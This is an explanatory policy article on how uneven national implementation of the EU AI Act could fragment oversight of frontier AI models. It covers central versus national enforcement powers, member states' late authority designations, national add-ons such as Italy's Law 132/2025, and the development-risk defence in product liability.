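# How uneven national implementation could fragment oversight of frontier AI models

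## How shared AI rules reach national authorities

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, is a single law for 27 countries. The European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, while national authorities supervise most of the products that other firms build with those models. Outside Europe, binding rules are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write some of them into law.

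Suppose an imaginary American company sells one of the most capable AI models in all 27 EU countries, and an imaginary Danish firm uses that model to build a tool for sorting job applications, which it sells just as widely. If the problem lies in the model itself, the European Commission is responsible for dealing with it. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate the model, restrict access to it and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the Commission began on 1 September by sending more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright.

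Complaints about the sorting tool go to a national authority. In early August 2026, four days after the Commission's new powers began, the Danish newspaper B.T. (2026) reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor. The Commission could therefore enforce the law for the model, but a job applicant in Copenhagen would have had trouble finding an authority to handle a complaint about the tool.

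### The model and the tool

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments and companies both use the word "frontier", and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" in 2025. The AI Act does not define the term "frontier model". Its closest legal category is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

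The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different applications. "High-impact capabilities" match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced of these models. A "systemic risk" is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to products further down the chain. The impact must come either from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

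Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that a model enters the legal category when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it. Its maker then has extra duties, including risk assessment and model evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Because the category is measured against the most advanced models, its threshold should rise with the technology, much as the meaning of "frontier" does. The legal category and the frontier may not match exactly, since a model the Commission designated two years ago may no longer be close to the most advanced.

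The Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system. The model is the trained component. The system is the application people use, with an interface and whatever else its maker has added. The Danish sorting tool is an AI system, and the Danish firm is what the Act calls a downstream provider, someone who integrates a model into their own system. A single company can provide both a model and a system. If the American firm puts its model into its own chatbot, the duties on the model continue to apply in addition to those on the system, according to *Recital 97* in the Act's preamble.

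The AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, alone supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems. They check products already on the market and can order corrections or impose fines.

### Why the Act is not "transposed"

EU lawmakers mostly use two kinds of legislation, directives and regulations, and people who write about the AI Act often confuse them. A directive requires each government to achieve a result but lets it choose how to achieve it. *European Union directives*, on the EU's official legal database EUR-Lex, cites the working-time directive, which sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on weekly hours but leaves each country to write its own law applying them. Writing a directive into national law is called transposition,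 and governments generally have about two years to do it.

Member states often transpose directives late. In September 2026 the Commission sent formal letters to 18 countries over just one part of the EU's electricity-market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). If a government still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can lead to a financial penalty, according to EUR-Lex's *Transposition*. Until a directive is transposed, a citizen can sometimes rely on it against the state, but not against another private party.

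Directives also differ in how far national governments may depart from the shared rule. Minimum harmonisation, often chosen because some countries already had higher standards, lets any government set stricter requirements than the shared rule but not weaker ones. Maximum harmonisation allows neither.

The AI Act is a regulation rather than a directive, so it applies directly and member states do not transpose it into national law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ends with the standard formula that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". An American model maker therefore has the same duties in Lisbon as in Tallinn, whether or not the Portuguese or Estonian parliament has debated them.

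The mistake is understandable, because all 27 countries do have work to do. A footnote in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) describes regulations as working without "far-reaching additional normative provisions" at national level. That wording leaves room for more limited national provisions, and the AI Act requires some.

Each country had to name at least a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 2 August 2025. The notifying authority designates the notified bodies, which are the organisations that certify certain products before sale. Each country must also set its own penalties for breaches of the Act. These can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, but they must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". By 2 August 2027, each country must have at least one regulatory sandbox running, alone or jointly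 with other countries. In a sandbox, companies develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before they sell it.

These arrangements determine who will check the Danish firm's sorting tool, what the penalty for a breach will be and where the firm can get advice beforehand. They don't change what the firm must do to the tool, but they decide whether those duties have any effect in practice.

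### When the rules start

The duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the main rules for high-risk AI systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The sensitive uses include recruitment, and the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example.

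The centrally enforced part of the Act therefore already applies, while the national authorities' largest task is at least a year away. Those authorities already have the Act's bans on certain practices to enforce, which have mostly applied since February 2025. But any claim about how evenly 27 authorities will police high-risk systems is an extrapolation from other laws.

### Four ways for countries to diverge

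National rules and enforcement can still differ after the EU has settled the shared text. A government can add its own rules, use the options in the text differently from its neighbours, act late or not at all, or enforce the same provisions with more or less vigour than others do. People tend to call all of this "fragmentation", which makes it hard to think about remedies.

Added rules are the most visible kind. The Act allows them in a few places, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole text. Governments may keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. For example, one country could require employers to consult staff representatives before using AI to manage people, while another might not. Governments wouldn't need this permission if the whole Act only set minimum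 standards, which suggests that lawmakers meant to stop countries from going beyond much of the rest. National security is a bigger gap because the Act doesn't cover it at all.

When shared rules give governments an option, a government complies with the law whether or not it uses that option. For example, the July 2026 amendments say countries "may allow" companies to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions in certain regulated products, including machinery, if the country first adopts a framework for such tests and notifies the Commission. A manufacturer might then be able to run a trial on a working factory floor in one country but have no legal route to the same trial in a neighboring country, even though the same text applies in both.

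Some governments have also not done the work required of them. Marcelin found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points for the AI Act had entries for eight of the 27 countries. When lawmakers moved the first date for the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, the main reasons they gave were that the technical standards companies need and the national authorities were not ready. Slow governments thus helped to postpone the rules for everyone, including countries that had met their deadline.

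Unequal enforcement is the hardest difference to see from outside, because the laws look the same on paper. One authority may have specialists who can examine a model-based product in detail, while another may have only a lawyer. Lawmakers were clearly worried about this. The preamble to the European Union's July amendments asks the Commission and national authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", and Marcelin cites researchers who expect problems because so much of the Act still depends on national bodies. Staffing is also a problem for central enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people, for every general-purpose model on the EU market. A small country will presumably find it even harder to hire people with the same skills.

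### What counts as gold-plating

Of these differences, only added rules are gold-plating in the strict sense, which means national requirements that go beyond the shared rule, but the term is also used much more broadly. *Clarifying Gold-Plating* (2012), from Regelrådet, Sweden's Better Regulation Council, noted that some people include more in the concept than others, which makes objective discussion difficult, and this is still the case fourteen years later.

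In a letter about a survey on gold-plating, the European Commission (2026) uses a definition that covers countries widening the scope of EU law, making its rules stricter or adding obligations. Needlessly burdensome procedures can also count. The definition applies when a country is "transposing or implementing" EU law, so it covers regulations such as the AI Act. BusinessEurope (2025), which lobbies for employers, has a longer list that includes leaving an exemption unused, applying a rule before the deadline and imposing stricter sanctions than necessary. But it ties gold-plating to the transposition of directives, so by its definition a country could not gold-plate the AI Act, which is a regulation.

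A count of gold-plating depends on the definition used. If BusinessEurope's longer list were applied to the AI Act, a government could be counted as gold-plating for setting higher fines, even though the Act requires every government to set its own penalties. The strict definition is more useful here because it covers only the differences a government creates by adding a requirement. Neglect and weak enforcement should be named separately because they need different remedies.

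### Three fears that do not always go together

Critics of uneven implementation worry about three outcomes. The first is regulatory arbitrage, where a company arranges its business to fall under the more lenient rule or supervisor. The second is inconsistent evaluation, where several authorities test the same model or product and reach conflicting results. The third is weaker oversight, where a risk grows because no authority is watching for it.

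A difference between countries doesn't always bring all three. Suppose one government does require employers to consult staff before they use the Danish tool. The firm's customers there face extra cost and delay, and the firm may decide not to sell there. The OECD's *Securing impact through monitoring and implementation* warns that governments often leave gold-plating unchecked, which can lead to unnecessary costs and a fragmented single market. But the added duty removes no safeguards, and if it affects safety at all, it probably improves it slightly.

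Where there is no supervisor, applicants lose the body that was supposed to act on their complaints, while the firm is unharmed and may even be glad. The effect of conflicting tests is harder to judge. If two authorities examine the same tool and disagree, they will annoy its maker and confuse its customers, but the second might also catch something that the first missed.

Arbitrage also requires a choice of enforcer. The Act covers anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices, so a model maker can't escape its duties by moving from Paris to Dublin or California. Moving helps only if it changes who enforces those duties. The Commission always enforces the rules for the model itself, but who enforces them for the tools that other firms build on it depends on how national authorities divide the work.

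Much of the political attention in Europe goes to the rules that member states add to EU law. In March 2026 the European Council, where the heads of government meet, called on member states to avoid this "gold-plating" and disproportionate national requirements. A government could repeal every extra rule it had and still have no authority to take the Copenhagen applicant's complaint.

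## Which powers over frontier models are central and which are national

Marcelin calls the AI Act's division of powers between the Commission and national authorities a hybrid enforcement model. The risk of fragmentation was part of the case for an EU law. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission (2025) warned that differing responses by national authorities could fragment the single market.

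Lawmakers changed the division of powers between central and national authorities in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Summaries give different dates for the Regulation, probably because several are possible. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council of national ministers took its decision on 29 June, the Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The Regulation itself is dated 8 July 2026 in the official text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

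### The Commission alone supervises the model

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, which the Act defines as a function of the Commission, so the two are legally the same body. Companies that make frontier models therefore answer to the EU's executive rather than to an independent regulator.

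According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act, every maker of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Makers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model presents systemic risk. The maker of any model that presents systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The company must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will.

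No national authority can fine a company for breaching these duties or order it to change the model. National governments can give their views before the AI Office evaluates a model, because the office must first consult the European AI Board, where every member state has a seat. Companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

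So far the Commission has preferred talks to formal orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with model makers as the AI Office's first tool, and formal powers as the fallback when talks are not enough. A national authority may therefore see little of how the AI Office supervises a particular model unless a dispute becomes formal.

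### Which systems the AI Office supervises

Article 75 extends central supervision from models to some of the systems that companies build on them. In the original version, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows alongside the new one, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and its model. That version did not explicitly make this power exclusive. Since July 2026, the power has been exclusive and has also covered systems developed by another company in the model developer's corporate group.

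The amended article adds AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. The Commission already designates and supervises these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Even when one company built both the model and the system, national authorities keep responsibility for four groups of systems:

- AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery
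- AI used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by law-enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI used in the administration of justice

The exception for police, border and financial bodies covers only systems that they provide themselves. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring system on it would stay under its national financial supervisor. If a frontier developer instead sold the bank a credit-scoring system based on the developer's own model, the developer would be the provider, and the AI Office would apparently supervise it.

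The exception is also awkwardly drafted. It applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that provision concerns financial institutions and does not mention police or border authorities. Lawmakers presumably meant the condition to apply only to the financial institutions.

The AI Office also has limited power over providers' customers. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. The European Commission's example is a bank that uses a CV-screening tool made by someone else. A deployer stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the system's provider. If a Danish employer misused the American company's chatbot to reject applicants, the AI Office would deal with the American company and a Danish authority would deal with the employer.

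The AI Office relies on national institutions even where its power is exclusive. Its staff can enter a company's premises, copy records and seal rooms, but if the company obstructs them, they need help from the national authority and sometimes the police. Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether it is necessary. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. For those under central supervision, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but must give the work to notified bodies, which national authorities designate.

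### How the two levels exchange cases and information

A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's control cannot open its own case against the provider. According to *Article 75*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended article, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the provider, describes the facts and identifies the rules the provider may have broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. In that reply, it only has to state whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why, and there is no deadline for the investigation itself.

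A national authority that suspects a problem in a model can ask the Commission to act under Article 88, where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. The article sets no deadline for a reply. The AI Office does have a deadline for formal alerts from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. If a majority of the panel's members back an alert about a model, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

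Firms that build on a model can complain too, through a channel the European Commission opened two days before its enforcement powers began (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Members of the public have a right to complain to a national authority. The Future of Life Institute thinks that right may extend to complaints about a model, which the authority could then take up with the Commission, but acknowledges that this reading is unconfirmed.

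A national authority can also ask the AI Office for information about a model if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it and has made all appropriate efforts to get it. The AI Office decides what information is relevant and must supply it within 30 days.

Reporting of serious incidents is divided in the same way as supervision. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a nationally supervised high-risk system reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened, usually within 15 days. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a major infrastructure disruption. The national authority must notify the Commission immediately.

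If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That may not be the country where the harm occurred. Suppose the American company sells its own hiring tool, the tool discriminates against applicants in Lisbon, and the company's representative is in Dublin. Article 75 requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority, but to consult other authorities only "where appropriate", so the Portuguese authority might not hear about the incident from the AI Office.

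Makers of the most advanced models report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not specify when reporting to national authorities is appropriate.

### One model in three products

Suppose the American company uses its model in its own chatbot, the Danish firm uses it in its hiring tool, and a German manufacturer uses it in diagnostic software. The diagnostic software counts as a medical device and needs an outside check before sale. The table shows who would be responsible once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

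| | American company's chatbot | Danish hiring tool | German medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervises the model | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Supervises the product's maker | AI Office | National market surveillance authority | Usually the national medical-device authority |
| Supervises outside organisations that use it | National authority | National authority | National authority |
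| Checks the product before sale | No outside check for an ordinary chatbot | No outside check | Notified body |
| Can demand the model's documentation from its maker | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| National route to model information | Reasoned request to the AI Office to take up the case | The Danish firm, then the AI Office | The manufacturer, then the AI Office |

Which authority supervises a product depends on who made it as well as what it does. If the American company launched its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it, because recruitment is not among the exceptions. Two competing tools could therefore use the same model for the same task and have different supervisors. If the American company bought the Danish firm, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the Danish tool too, since both companies would then belong to one group.

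The medical device stays under national supervision even if the American company makes it. The notified body would check the AI requirements together with the ordinary medical-device rules. It can do this under its existing medical-device designation if it meets some of the AI Act's conditions, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The manufacturer's incident reports under the AI Act would cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Medical-device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

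National authorities have a harder time getting the model's documentation than the Commission, which can request it directly from the American company. An authority investigating the Danish tool would start with the Danish firm. The authority can demand full access to the firm's documentation, the data used to develop the tool and, in some cases, the source code. But the Danish firm may know little about how the American company trained the model.

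The July amendments should help with this. Article 25, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. These must be enough for the maker to comply fully with the Act. The requirement applies to suppliers of general-purpose models even if they release the models under an open-source licence.

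The national authority might also approach the American company's representative in the EU. The Act requires most model makers based outside the EU to appoint one, and the representative must keep the technical documentation available to both the AI Office and national authorities for ten years. But the explicit duty to hand over everything needed to show compliance applies only to requests from the AI Office. If the representative refused a national request, the authority would probably need to use the 30-day procedure.

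Under the amended Article 25, a company must normally help anyone who turns its system into a high-risk one, by providing documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a notice and turned a chatbot into a hiring tool could therefore have the duties of a high-risk system's provider without a right to the developer's help under this provision.

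### What governments can still decide

The Act lets national governments set their own rules in four main areas, three of which have little to do with the model.

National governments have some discretion over worker protection and over police use of real-time remote biometric identification, for example cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. The Act permits this police use only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, and only if the country has passed a law authorising it. Governments can restrict remote biometric identification further.

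Penalties can also vary by country, but only for systems under national supervision. The AI Office imposes fines for the systems it supervises, using the scales in Article 99, and the Commission fines model makers. A country with low penalties could therefore impose a low fine on the Danish firm, but it could not lower the American company's fine for breaching its duties as a model maker.

National security is the only one of the four areas that might give governments power over the model itself. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect governments' powers over national security, whoever exercises them. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Recital 24*, reproduced from the preamble by the Future of Life Institute, traces the military exclusion partly to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security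 to the member states. A model on general sale is not used exclusively for these purposes, so a government that wanted to regulate it would have to rely on its broader security powers.

### Could a member state demand its own safety tests?

Suppose Denmark passed a law barring companies from offering a frontier model there until a Danish laboratory had tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The argument against this law depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

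The Act exists to remove differences between national rules. EU lawmakers based both the Act and the July amendments on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them align national laws so that the single market works. A Danish test that kept a model out of Denmark would be the kind of obstacle that Article 114 lets lawmakers remove. But the legal basis alone can't settle the question, because lawmakers have also used Article 114 for minimum harmonisation.

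A better argument is that the Act already regulates the matter. Under Article 1, it sets harmonised rules for placing general-purpose models on the market. Article 55 requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols, including adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A Danish test of whether models help with biological weapons would largely overlap with these evaluations. Denmark would have a better case for testing less capable models, for which the Act requires no such evaluation, although the Commission could reply that lawmakers exempted those models deliberately.

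The Act's free-movement clause is the most direct obstacle. The opening paragraph of the preamble states that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. Denmark could object that the preamble guides judges in interpreting the law but has no binding force of its own, and that the clause refers to AI systems rather than models. The second objection seems weak in practice, because a ban on the American company's model would also keep its chatbot off the Danish market.

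The exclusive power in Article 88 stops Denmark from enforcing the EU's duties on model makers, but it does not directly cover the laboratory, which would be enforcing a Danish duty. Even so, a court would probably ask why lawmakers put one institution in charge of supervising frontier models if 27 governments could each set and enforce a similar test.

Denmark would then need an exception. Its power to set penalties applies to breaches of the Act and doesn't let it create new duties for model makers. The provision on biometric identification concerns a particular use. The worker-protection clause is more promising, since Denmark might use it to forbid employers to manage staff with AI unless the underlying model had passed a certain test. That rule would bind employers rather than the American company, and the model would stay on the market for everyone else.

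National security remains Denmark's best argument, since biological weapons are a security matter. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telephone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. Denmark would have to show why a general condition on commercial sales falls under its security powers when the Act already deals with severe risks from the same models. Article 114 also allows governments to adopt stricter rules in narrow circumstances, but only with the Commission's approval.

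A compulsory test before sale would therefore probably be unlawful. The argument is strongest for models that the Act already treats as presenting systemic risk, which will include most frontier models. Denmark could still test a model that its intelligence service planned to use, invite companies to submit models voluntarily, or ask the Commission to evaluate a model.

Under Article 82, a national authority can also order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still threatens people's safety or rights. If the Danish authority ordered changes to the hiring tool, the firm would have to correct every affected copy it had sold in the EU, and the Commission would decide whether the order was justified. The authority still couldn't order the American company to retrain the model.

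## What EU member states have added and what they have left undone

A national authority can act against an AI system only once its government has given it the job, and most governments were late. In *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto (2025) found that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced which authorities they would use.

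### How many countries have an authority

One common measure is the European Commission's public list of single points of contact, the national offices that deal with the EU and the public on AI matters. An April 2026 copy of the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight countries, as in Marcelin's March count: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission marked the last three as awaiting a final national decision.

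Some of the other 19 countries did have a supervisor. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Four of them (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) were blank on the Commission's April list, although Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January. The list can also overstate progress. Latvia appeared on it without any mark, but the Institute knew only of a ministry report recommending which bodies to appoint.

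Twelve more countries had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed no authority. The Act's bans on certain AI practices had applied for 16 months by then, but no market surveillance authority in those six countries was responsible for enforcing them.

Cullen International, a company that tracks digital regulation, reported a lower number the same month. Of the 21 countries it surveyed, only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had a national AI law in force. Part of the difference is Ireland, which was ready by the Institute's measure but not by Cullen International's. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) had announced 15 authorities the previous September, and Euronews (2025) reported that the government claimed to be among the few that were fully ready. But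 Ireland had named the authorities in a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, and its full AI law was still a bill.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a more recent map from the Irish research centre ADAPT, lists 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU's 27 plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as of 1 September. It classes 67% of the countries as federated, meaning they spread powers across existing sector regulators, and 26.7% as centralised.

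Those percentages are uncertain. The centralised group includes Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had appointed no authority as of June, so the map may combine planned authorities with appointed ones. It also includes the Netherlands, whose draft law would divide the work among ten authorities, and Germany, whose new law gives roles to the financial regulator, product inspectors and state governments. Counting the Netherlands and Germany as federated would raise that group's share to 73%.

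The number of bodies depends even more on who is counting. Cabas Arráiz found 41 market surveillance authorities. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS, includes every product inspector that might come across AI in its own field, such as Greece's recycling agency. CMS also wrote that all member states had notified their authorities on time, which is hard to reconcile with the blanks on the Commission's list. The firm seems to have counted bodies that governments had already notified under older product laws.

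### What happens to governments that miss the deadline

The Commission warns on its website that it may open infringement proceedings against countries without an AI authority. In autumn 2025 the law firm DLA Piper said such proceedings were widely expected. None seems to have begun yet, and governments have little reason to hurry, given the record under other EU regulations.

In November 2026 the Commission sent its first formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over the Deforestation Regulation, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The four countries should have named their authorities by 30 December 2023, so the Commission took almost three years to send the letters, and the countries then had two more months to reply. The Commission accused three of them of not designating authorities "and/or" not notifying it, so it is unclear from its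 summary whether those countries had no authority or had merely failed to report one.

In an earlier and larger case, 18 countries received letters for failing to appoint a coordinator under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing, according to Agence Europe. By June 2026, only four of those 18 had designated both AI authorities, compared with five of the nine countries that received no letter. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the gaps are due to ordinary administrative delay rather than any objection to regulating AI.

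### Germany divides up the work

Germany's implementing law took effect almost a year after the deadline, on 29 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act for the implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation entered into force*. Section 1 of the official text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), limits the law to AI systems, so it gives no German authority power over general-purpose models.

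Most of the text allocates responsibilities. The Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy, is the default supervisor. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI directly connected to regulated financial services, and existing inspectors keep the products they already check. A three-member chamber inside the agency handles sensitive uses such as policing and border control, and the chamber must not take instructions from anyone. State-level authorities supervise the AI that state bodies use.

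Under one odd clause, the Network Agency needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers against a federal tax authority it suspects of breaking the AI Act. If the two don't agree by the agency's deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which is itself responsible for the tax administration.

*The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, finds "no gold plating", and that seems right. The German law sets fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that the Act's own scale of fines doesn't cover, such as failing to carry out a required fundamental-rights assessment, but the Act requires every member state to set penalties. Late in the process, a parliamentary committee added a non-public register of AI systems in critical infrastructure, but Article 49 of the Act already requires these systems to be registered nationally.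 A frontier developer selling a control system for the German power grid would have to register it, as it would in any other member state.

Simmons & Simmons point out that the law has no binding way to settle disagreements between German authorities and no fines for public bodies. These omissions may matter more than anything the law adds.

A country that adds no requirements of its own to the AI Act can also differ from its neighbours because of older laws. The legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that German works councils, which represent employees, have co-determination rights over AI tools that monitor staff. These rights affect employers who buy such tools and, indirectly, the firms that sell them.

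### Italy adds the most

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, implements the Act by naming the National Cybersecurity Agency as market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy as notifying authority. The law also goes well beyond the Act. According to DLA Piper's summary, it requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, sets disclosure rules for professionals who use AI in their work, adds safeguards in healthcare and the workplace, and introduces criminal penalties for harmful deepfakes.

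DLA Piper nevertheless says the law is designed not to add obligations beyond those at EU level, and Article 3 of the law says the same for AI systems and general-purpose models. This can be true only if the law's additions concern matters outside the AI Act. That is plausible for the deepfake offence, which punishes the person who spreads the fake. It is less plausible for parental consent, because a company like OpenAI has to build the consent step into its chatbot for Italian users.

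Two parts of the law relate more directly to AI models. The first amends Italian copyright law to make it an offence to extract text or data from online works in breach of the EU's text-and-data-mining rules, including with AI. Companies train frontier models on material from the web, so the offence could cover their data collection, at least where it takes place in Italy.

The other part instructed the Italian government to issue decrees within 12 months on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI systems. The decrees cannot add to the AI Act's obligations for anything the Act covers, so the government has little room to write a strict one, which could have a large effect on a frontier developer.

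### Denmark and Spain are half finished

Denmark's implementing act, *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (Retsinformation, 2025), dates from May 2025 and has been in force since 2 August 2025. It gives market surveillance powers to the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration. Yet in August 2026 B.T. reported that the country had no national supervisor to take complaints, which appears to contradict the act.

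The powers that came with the job probably explain this. *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Stage Olsen, 2025), the digital minister's written presentation of the bill to parliament, described the bill's purpose as a framework for supervising prohibited forms of AI. An authority could therefore act against a Danish employer that used AI to read its staff's emotions, which the EU bans in most cases. The Danish hiring tool in the earlier examples is high-risk but legal, and Denmark seems to need further legislation before anyone can police it. It has until December 2027, when the duties on such tools begin.

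B.T.'s report and the Future of Life Institute's count can therefore both be right. The Danish act adds no requirements for model makers.

Spain, by contrast, has an agency but no finished law. It set up its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. A bill would put AESIA in charge of most of the bans, the transparency rules and high-risk systems in five areas, including recruitment. Cullen International still listed the law as a proposal in June 2026.

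The Spanish bill follows the Act closely. When presenting it in March 2025, the government advertised a new power to withdraw an AI system temporarily from the Spanish market after a serious incident. The Act already lets national authorities restrict or withdraw dangerous systems, so this is mostly a national version of an existing power. As in Germany and Denmark, the power would apply to AI systems rather than the models they are built on, and the AI Office now supervises most of the systems that frontier developers build on their own models.

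### The Product Liability Directive gives governments a real choice

The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, takes effect only through national laws, whereas the AI Act is directly binding but needs national laws to make it work. The directive lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must pass these laws by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that companies place on the market after that date.

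The directive mostly uses maximum harmonisation, but it leaves governments one choice that matters for AI, concerning the development-risk defence. Under this defence, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

Under Article 18, a country that already denied manufacturers this defence may continue to do so. A country may also remove the defence for specific categories of products, if a public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. Before doing so, it must notify the Commission and normally wait up to six months for an opinion. Under the previous directive, from 1985, Finland and Luxembourg had removed the defence almost entirely, while Spain had removed it for food and medicines.

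Suppose the American company's model has a flaw that makes the German manufacturer's diagnostic software miss tumours in certain patients, and no test known anywhere could have revealed it. The model counts as a component of the software, so an injured patient can sue either company. If 200 patients in each of two countries have losses averaging €50,000, the claims total €10 million per country. The companies owe that full amount in a country without the defence, however carefully they tested, but owe nothing in a country with it if they can prove that the flaw was undiscoverable.

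Under EU rules on cross-border claims, the law of the country where the injured person lives usually applies if the product was sold there. A frontier developer's exposure therefore depends on where people injured by its products live, so the American company wouldn't reduce its exposure by moving its headquarters.

The difference may be smaller than the example suggests, because the defence is hard to use. Courts look at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, rather than what the company knew, and researchers publish a great deal about how AI models fail. The flaw must also remain undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it may control it for years. If, six months after release, someone published a test that exposed the tumour flaw, the company could lose the defence.

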